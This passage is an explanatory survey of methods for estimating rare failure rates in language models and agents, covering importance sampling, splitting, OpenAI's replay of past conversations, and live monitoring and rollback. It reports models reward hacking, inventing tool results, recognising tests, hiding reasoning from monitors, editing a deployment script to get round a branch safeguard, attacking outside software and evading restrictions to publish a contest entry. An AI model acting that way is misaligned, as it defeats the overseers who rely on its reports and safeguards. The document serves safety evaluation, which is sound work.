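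(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose that only two replies to a prompt are harmful, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.00009 and B with probability 0.00001, so the true elicitation probability is one in 10,000. The proposal gives A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time. Each A then has a weight of 0.00009/0.3 = 0.0003, and each B has a weight of 0.0001. A hundred replies from the proposal will contain about 30 As and 10 Bs, and the estimate is

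(30 × 0.0003 + 10 × 0.0001)/100 = 0.0001,

which is correct. A hundred replies from the original model would have only a 1% chance of containing anything harmful.

The method fails when the proposal misbehaves in a different way from the original. Suppose instead that the original gives B with probability 0.00009 and A with probability 0.00001, while the proposal gives A 40% of the time and B only once in 10,000 replies. In 99 runs out of 100, no B appears and the estimate is 0.00001, ten times too low. In the remaining run, a single B has a weight of 0.9 and raises the estimate to about 0.009, 90 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, but a researcher who does one run will almost always get a figure that is far too low, along with about 40 harmful examples that seem to support it.

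*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token, given random inputs of a certain kind. The models had one, two or four layers, small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and get reference values by counting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later used the same setting to test methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The reference values are uncertain at the low end, because even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

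Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searched for inputs that would make the model produce the target token. In later tests by Parulekar and Liu, the search often found none for the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's other method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its output. It splits each activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then recombines the parts from n real inputs into n² artificial activations. This avoids estimates of zero but assumes the two parts are independent. The method's estimates were generally too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

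Angell and colleagues moved from single tokens to full replies, using activation steering to build their proposals. They averaged a model's activations over unsafe examples, subtracted the average over safe ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model wrote. Strong steering makes harmful replies common but can also make them unlike anything the original model would write. The researchers therefore mixed the steered model's word choices with the original's, or switched to the original model after the first few words. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests.

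Estimates from 1,000 replies per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested for flattery and made-up facts. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting across their experiments, and that they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Their direct check works only down to a rate of about one in 10,000, because at that rate 10,000 replies contain only one example on average. They excluded requests from the comparison if the direct count included no harmful replies. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4, and are not supported by any direct count.

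### A small change of wording

Angell and colleagues then used their lower-compute estimates to study how the wording of a request affects the risk of a harmful reply. They had the language model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get past the models' refusals. The rewordings kept roughly the same meaning but often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was about one in a million. The worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", raised it to 19%, roughly 200,000 times higher. The original estimate was too low to check by counting harmful replies, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful replies after far fewer samples.

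If users chose evenly among the 26 versions of that question, at least 0.7% would get a harmful reply, about 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. Nearly all the risk could come from a single wording that an ordinary test set would probably leave out. A developer who wants to know what a whole population of users will encounter therefore learns little from a very precise estimate for one prompt.

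Angell and colleagues next asked whether estimates for many prompts could predict the worst result on new ones. They used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict how high the probabilities would go in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But most questions probably had versions in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting probabilities for new questions.

### Approaching a rare event in steps

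Importance sampling needs a good proposal distribution from the start. Splitting methods instead work toward the rare event through a series of milder events, called levels. The probability of the rare event is the product of the chances of reaching each level from the one before. With six levels and a one-in-ten chance at each, that probability is one in a million. At each level, the researcher keeps the samples that came closest to the rare event, makes varied copies of them, and measures how many copies reach the next level. Errors also multiply, so if each of the six estimates is 20% too high, the final estimate is about three times the true value.

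Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this idea to replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves endlessly. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's replies, so it also works on proprietary models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one experiment they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens. A tenth of the prompts produced 492 tokens or more. Among prompts similar to those, a tenth produced at least 1,022, and a tenth of the next group produced at least 2,243. In the last group 23.3% reached 6,000. The estimate is

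0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about one in 4,300. This took 3,700 replies. The same number of ordinary samples would contain fewer than one example on average.

Across 12 models, the estimates ranged from about two in 10,000 to certainty. Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only within the range these comparisons cover. One could add more levels to estimate probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion, but nobody has checked the results there.

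Parulekar and Liu used splitting on the activations of Wu and Hilton's small models. At each level, they scored samples by how far the target token led or trailed its strongest competitor. The method, GA-AMLS, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion with less systematic error than quadratic logit decomposition, though its errors varied more from token to token. It draws samples from a formula fitted to the activations, and the researchers traced some severe underestimates to places where the formula fitted poorly.

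The better method depended on how the researchers scored errors. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched the older method for the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer the less accurate method, since it is less likely to give false reassurance.

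*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics to sample full texts and estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories would produce a passage that is very hard to read. The method starts from one passage, cuts it at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a rule that favors difficult text. The researchers strengthened this preference in ten stages and then removed its effect mathematically, much as importance sampling does.

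With the same budget of about 400 million tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could measure. It also found an odd failure in which the model wrote a name and then repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The estimates of the lowest probabilities were still rough. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly 100%, and Dorman and colleagues say only that they are probably of the right order of magnitude. All the main results came from a single opening line about a rhinoceros.

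All of these step-by-step methods need a score that rises as the model gets closer to the behavior. Length, reading difficulty and the margin between two tokens all work as scores, but many serious failures have no obvious equivalent. For example, an agent either deletes the backups or leaves them alone, and 100 tasks in which it left them alone may not show when it came closest to deleting them. Dorman and colleagues recommend building a smoother substitute measure for such cases. A developer might score how often an agent considers a forbidden action, but the estimate would then depend on whether considering the action leads to taking it.

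### Where the results conflict

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods on equal terms and got much less encouraging results. They drew a billion replies from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They then chose 21 pairs of a prompt and a behavior, with true rates from one in ten to one in 100,000. Each behavior was something a simple text search can recognize, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. The methods received only a yes or no for each reply, with no measure of how close it had come to showing the behavior. The benchmark mainly tested whether a method could use little compute to produce realistic examples of the behavior, in the same proportions as the original model.

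No method produced realistic examples with little computing. Adding an instruction or steering the model took little computing, but the examples were very different from real ones, and using more computing didn't fix this. In one test on profanity, steering produced mostly gibberish. Training a model on real examples worked better, but the researchers had to collect those examples by ordinary sampling, which takes the large amount of computing that these methods are meant to avoid.

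Xun and colleagues also used each method to estimate the rates by importance sampling, with 960 replies per estimate. The best of the methods that needed little compute, which relied on well-chosen instructions, were off by a factor of between 20 and 90 on average. The most accurate method without further refinement was off by a factor of about four and took roughly 4 million runs of the model. Four million ordinary replies would contain about 40 examples of even the rarest behavior in the benchmark, enough to estimate its rate with a standard error of about 16%. For these behaviors, a developer with that much compute would get a better estimate by counting examples in ordinary replies.

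This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Angell and colleagues that steering cuts the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20. Part of the difference is that Xun and colleagues include the resources used to build each proposal, while the lower figure is based only on the replies used for the estimates. The difference in the behaviors studied probably matters more. Steering met the benchmark's minimum standard for profanity and Chinese characters, but always failed for mentions of ChatGPT or goblins. Angell and colleagues mostly studied refusals, and earlier research had already found a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Their results may hold for refusals but be a poor guide to failures for which nobody has found such a direction.

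The errors also tend to fall on the dangerous side. As in the example with replies A and B, a proposal that covers only some forms of a behavior usually gives an estimate that is too low. The number of replies needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

e^D / (share of the proposal's replies that show the behavior),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the proposal's examples cover the real ones. If half of the proposal's replies show the behavior, a D of 5 calls for about 300 replies and a D of 10 for about 44,000. For one profanity task, an instruction-based proposal had a D of about 25, which calls for at least 80 billion replies. Ordinary sampling finds that behavior about once in 18,000.

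When the required number of replies was below the 960 available, the typical estimate was about 7% too low. Importance sampling can therefore be very accurate with a good proposal. But calculating D requires real examples of the behavior, and a developer with enough of them would have little need for the method.

The problem persisted with larger models. Xun and colleagues tried the low-compute methods on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using two tasks for each model, and the examples were still far from realistic. On longer replies that another language model had to judge, such as false claims to have a human body, every method did worse than on the main benchmark.

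### What each estimate depends on

Every figure in these studies applies only to a particular set of prompts. RARETRAP builds its prompts by using a second, often smaller, language model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. When Eshra and colleagues changed that second model, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B generated more than 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of one set of prompts and 0.9% of another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not estimate how often the behavior happens in use.

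Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their results show how well the method works on a larger number of prompts, but not on different kinds of prompts. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it. None of the methods solves evaluation awareness, since more efficient sampling in a test can't show how the model behaves outside it. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids some of these difficulties by starting from recorded conversations, but it can't estimate such low rates.

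The estimate depends just as much on how the behavior is defined. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the target sentence for chlorine gas named two household products in a certain order, so a reply that reversed them would not have counted. Searching for a keyword catches more versions, but also catches replies that use the word harmlessly. The total probability of all versions could be far higher than a developer's forecast for one narrow version.

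When failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can far outnumber them, and more efficient sampling only makes the wrong figure more precise. Steering the search toward flagged replies can make this worse, because it will also find harmless replies that the grader wrongly flags. Someone has to read the examples the search finds before anyone relies on the rate.

Finally, nearly all of this evidence comes from single replies, many of them short. In Xun and colleagues' main benchmark, replies stopped at 50 tokens, and in Dorman and colleagues' work, the stories continued for 100. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can respond freely. An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of choices, and each one changes the files, messages and web pages it sees next.

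Angell and colleagues give a formula, which they have not tested, for extending importance sampling to conversations by multiplying the weights for successive turns. If a steered agent were 1.2 times as likely as the original to take each of 50 steps, the weight for the whole task would be about one in 9,000. Small differences between tasks would then make the weights vary enormously, and the estimate could depend on only a few tasks. To try the formula on agents, a developer would also need a simulated user for every conversation and a fresh copy of the agent's files and tools for every run.

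## Forecasts from replayed traffic, checked after release

Deployment simulation estimates rates on prompts from real users, whereas the laboratory methods use prompts written by researchers or other models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also compared their forecasts with the rates they measured after each model's public release, which directly tests whether developers can trust such estimates.

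### From old conversations to a forecast

A company that runs model Y and plans to release model X goes through five steps:

1. It picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which is the prefix, and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
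3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that the company does not yet track.
4. The company adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for each grader, and counts how many replies the graders flag. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, it runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the results with the forecast.

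Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 four questions and the third is sampled. GPT-5.4 is given the first two questions with GPT-5.2's answers, and generates its own answer to the third. The fourth question can't be used, because the user wrote it after reading GPT-5.2's answer to the third. Each simulation therefore covers a single reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

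The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. The conversations came from four successive reasoning models, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate speech or reinforcing delusions. The other nine mostly involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background.

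The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best test of the method. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation once the model was in use, and registered the final set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until the next day, so the final set was blind to the outcome, though it was made after release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

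### How close the forecasts came

For some release decisions, it is enough to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the rates of these kinds of content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation was right for 84% of changes this large.

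Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts occurred because no model wrote extremist content in response to those prompts, so the set showed no change at any of the three releases. Without extremism, the simulation would score nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven out of ten. Still, GPT-5.4 produced extremist content about 46 times per million replies in real use, and Challenging Prompts had not elicited any, though it was designed to be difficult.

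Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts and the measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviors are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only which behaviors are common and which are rare would also get a high correlation. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

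The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
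| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate, and OpenAI could have learned from it that the rate was about to triple. But five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, all of them too low. Four are in the table, and the fifth was for false claims of having had experiences in the physical world. Some forecasts also rest on very few examples. With about 200,000 prefixes, a forecast of 1.3 in 100,000 means the grader flagged about two replies.

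An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation did better than this for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. In the researchers' test, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would arise by chance about two times in three (p = 0.66). For a forecast p and K incidents in N replies, the score was

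−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p))/N,

where lower is better. The score measures how surprising the outcome was given the forecast, and common behaviors weigh most in the average. Made-up facts alone decided the result. Without that one behavior, the simulation would have had the better average.

The researchers initially recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7. That mistake made the "no change" forecast look less accurate than it was, so the simulation appeared more accurate on average, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and reported the less favorable figure.

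Williams and colleagues also found and corrected an error in the rates derived from Challenging Prompts. After the correction, the simulation gave better estimates for six of the nine kinds of content (p = 0.047), but they caution that the result can't count as confirmation because the change was made late. The forecasts registered in March, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

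The simulation outperformed a forecast of no change mainly for behaviors whose rates changed substantially. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviors where GPT-5.4's rate differed from its predecessor's by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer would ideally use the simulation for the first group and the old rates for the second, but doesn't know before release which group a behavior belongs to.

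### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This form of reward hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. They report that their audit of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But they did this test in hindsight, and the behavior was common in GPT-5.1, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would find something rare.

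After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also audited real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. They concluded that no new kind occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. Even if both assumptions hold, a new kind of failure could still happen up to about 286 times a day in the imaginary service with 10 million daily tasks.

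The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was also for calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 in 100,000 and a measured rate of 35.2 in 100,000. Chance in sampling can't explain the gap, because 200,000 replies should have contained about 70 examples at the measured rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own users. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the simulated rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4→5.4) the simulated rate on prefixes from its own users, and r(5.4) the rate measured in real use. The ratio of the forecast to the measured rate then splits into two parts:

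r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)].

Forecast errors come from prompt shift, the effect of using old conversations in place of new ones, and environment mismatch, the effect of any difference between the simulated product and the real one. Environment mismatch caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the real product exactly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so environment mismatch must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error.

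The researchers suspect the main problem was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the live product's. Engineers can reduce such mismatches, but they can't avoid prompt shift by collecting next month's conversations in advance. The two errors can also cancel. If the mismatch halves a rate and prompt shift doubles it, the forecast will look perfect until one of them changes.

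A developer can calculate the full split only after release, because it needs conversations with the new model. Before release, the closest substitute is to simulate the current model and compare the result with its known rate. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.2, while the measured rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives 54, which is closer to the measured 63.4. But the same method makes the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the measured rate was 110. The bias varies too much from one model to the next for a simple correction to be reliable.

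Prompt shift was the smaller problem in these releases. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. The researchers had drawn prefixes from a period of weeks or months, and they now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods.

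### Whether the model can tell

An estimate made before release can forecast behavior in use only if the model behaves the same way in the test. Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9–100% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. They often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork. OpenAI reports that the copies classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones.

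The worst case is again a model that never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. Let a be the share of test tasks that it recognizes, and b the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. Then

measured rate / true rate = (1 − a)/(1 − b).

With a at 98.9% and b at 5.4%, the test underestimates the rate by a factor of about 86. With a at 5.1%, as in the simulation, the error almost disappears. Real models are probably not this extreme. The copies of GPT-5.2 were answering a direct question, and a model working on a task may never check whether it is in a test.

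The researchers therefore also looked at GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 1.2–26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests, the model wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62–76% of the test samples and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

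Outside evaluators have found the same difficulty with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings from Apollo Research, which had three days to test the model. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra stated that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates from its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. The news site Transformer points out that Astra also puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it may recognize tests more often than it says.

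Recognizing a test can also raise the measured rate. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, sometimes after spotting real flaws in the simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions. The test may exaggerate the danger, unless Astra would also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as the Claude model did.

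### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chatbot's reply can often be regenerated from the text of the conversation alone, but a coding agent's work may involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. Williams and colleagues tested simulated tools on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The language model that stands in for the tools has help from four sources:

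- the recorded conversation, so that an identical command gets the same result as before;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose the simulated version half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it. OpenAI reports that when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on tasks from its own use, the rates of misaligned behavior matched the real ones, "just about, within error bars".

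The recorded conversation is less helpful when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one. This is a serious weakness for rare failures, because the developer is looking for behavior the old agent never showed, and the simulator then has to generate responses with little help from the recording. Simulations also fool the judge less often than before. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, picked the simulated version about 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The simulations may have become less realistic, or the newer judge may be better at spotting them.

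### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI has used the method for several releases since GPT-5.4 but has published little evidence of how accurate the forecasts were. For example, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate the company's harassment policy. The share that reaches users should be lower, because this figure is for the model alone and other safeguards block some replies. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases.

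The simulation also suggested that GPT-5.5 would present made-up facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives, and planned to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that a developer without time to investigate the flaws in its test has to assume the worst case until it has investigated them.

OpenAI was unable to check these forecasts fairly. By the time it released GPT-5.6 Sol, it had changed the simulation so much that GPT-5.5's measured rates were no longer fully comparable with the estimates. This check is the fifth step of the method and shows whether the forecasts were accurate, so the method was left incomplete for the first release after the study. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old graders and software running until the check is complete.

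OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would partly cancel. It forecast that the new model would conceal uncertainty 10% less often and falsely claim to have finished work about 30% less often. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking and no new kind of misalignment. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not adjust for testing many behaviors at once, so about one behavior in ten would appear to change even if none had.

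A second set of forecasts covered coding agents used inside OpenAI. The company's monitor rates misbehavior from 0 to 4, where level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation predicted more level-3 actions by GPT-5.6 Sol than by GPT-5.5, and monitoring of actual staff use showed increases "of similar magnitude". This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, although OpenAI gives no rates for comparison. Some of the prefixes came from staff who were already using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast drew partly on the use it was meant to predict.

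For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at level 3, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. With so few flags, the true fall could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%, even if the monitor made no mistakes. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception.

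Part of the fall may also come from how OpenAI measured misbehavior. It judged these tasks by reading the chain of thought, and its other tests found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Astra could therefore have received fewer flags even if it misbehaved just as often.

Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. The close match found for GPT-5.2 in chat therefore did not hold for Astra as a coding agent. By the worst-case formula above, this difference would make the measured rate only about 9% too low. The error could be much larger if Astra recognizes simulations without saying so, or recognizes them mainly in the tasks where it would otherwise misbehave. When OpenAI excluded tasks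 in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer level-3 flags.

Neither model received a flag at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, no flags in 54,218 tasks gives a 95% upper bound of one in 18,000 on the rate. In the imaginary service, a rate that high would produce about 550 such events a day.

### Public conversations as a substitute

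All of these results come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat them without its private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat prefixes and compared the resulting rates with those measured in ChatGPT.

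With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to find large differences between models but should not rely on it for small ones. 100,000 replies are also too few for the rarest behaviors. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, they would contain about five examples of extremist content.

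An outside auditor usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat was built from ChatGPT conversations, so it may work less well for other companies' models, and it has not been validated as a substitute for agent traffic.

### What old conversations can't contain

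The lowest rate the method can measure is about one in 200,000 messages, because it uses roughly 200,000 prefixes and a behavior that rare would appear only once among them on average. Even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs in one in 10 million. For failures that rare, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling, but they have not tested this.

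The ChatGPT sample excludes temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and programs that call the model directly. It also excludes users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Someone who plans to misuse a model may well prefer one of these routes, so the measured rates could be too low for the users a developer worries about most.

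Old conversations also can't show how people will use tools that didn't exist at the time. If the imaginary company gave its agents access to bank accounts for the first time, no earlier prefix would contain a request to pay an invoice. Neither more prefixes nor oversampling would help. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken as evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities.

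The method therefore estimates failure rates before a release from observations of an earlier one. A company launching its first agent has no conversations to replay, and would have to collect them through internal use or a staged rollout. A rollout to 1% of the imaginary service's traffic would take ten days to gather a million tasks. A failure with a rate of one in 10 million would have about a 10% chance of occurring in real use during those ten days. It would have the same chance of appearing when the company replayed the million tasks with its next model.

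## How live monitoring and staged rollout limit harm

A replay of old conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks, so the imaginary company is likely to learn about it from live use. The number of victims then depends on how reliably the monitor flags the failure and how many tasks the agents complete before someone stops them.

### From the event to the repair

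Suppose at nine on Monday morning a customer asks an agent to tidy up an old project, and the agent deletes a folder that another team is still using. A monitor flags the deletion within half an hour. The flag joins a queue of about 10,000 false alarms, and a reviewer reaches it at nine on Tuesday and confirms it is real, so the detection delay is one day. By nine on Thursday the company has moved all its customers back to the previous model, which makes the response time two days. It restores the folder from a backup and starts work on a repair.

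Any of these steps can fail. The monitor may miss the deletion or never receive a record of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and other use involving tools. In the wider system that replaced it, classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. That target doesn't cover the time before a concern surfaces or events that the system never surfaces.

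A reviewer may also dismiss a correct flag. People often miss one dangerous action among many harmless ones, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows. The coding agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. For each of 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one such request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and trained reviewers would probably do better.

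Even when a reviewer takes a flag seriously, they may delay acting because a pause is clearly disruptive and the early evidence is often ambiguous. If OpenAI's monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. By default, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule is practical only if these alarms are rare or each pause affects a small part of the service. The imaginary company could pause a single task for half an hour after each of its 10,000 daily false alarms, but it could not pause the whole service each time.

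To roll back, the company needs a backup of the folder and a previous model that it can still run, and the previous model may have the same fault. Effects outside the company's own systems may be impossible to undo. When OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions and posted a solution to a public machine-learning contest, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a Claude model. The solution, a faster training method, hurt no one, but a leaked password could spread just as quickly.

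A repair is hard to check. The company can give the repaired agent Monday's request again, but an agent that fails only sometimes may behave well by luck. OpenAI notes that its own replays don't always reproduce the original misbehavior, partly because of randomness. If the old agent deleted the folder in one replay out of ten, the company would need 29 clean replays to show with 95% confidence that the repaired agent deletes it less often, and that result would cover only one request. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, argues that developers can succeed if they use such failures to find the underlying problem, but that patching each symptom amounts to "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI reports one deeper repair. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training for that skill kept the model within bounds for longer.

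### How many events to expect

In this example, three days pass between the first detected event and the end of the harmful activity. The expected total number of events is the expected number up to the first detected one plus the expected number during those three days.

Let R be the monitor's recall, and assume that every event has the same independent chance of detection. The first detected event is then the kth event with probability (1 − R)^(k−1) × R, and the expected number of events up to and including it is

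Σ k × (1 − R)^(k−1) × R = 1/R.

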